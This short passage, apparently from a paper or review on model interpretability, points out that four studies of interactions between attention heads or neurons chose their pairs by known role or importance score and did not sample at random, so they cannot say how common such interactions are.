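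None of the four studies took a random sample of pairs. Three examined heads with documented roles in the same task, and Liu and colleagues chose neurons with high importance scores. These studies can show that particular interactions are large, but they give no estimate of how common or strong interactions are among a model's other pairs.
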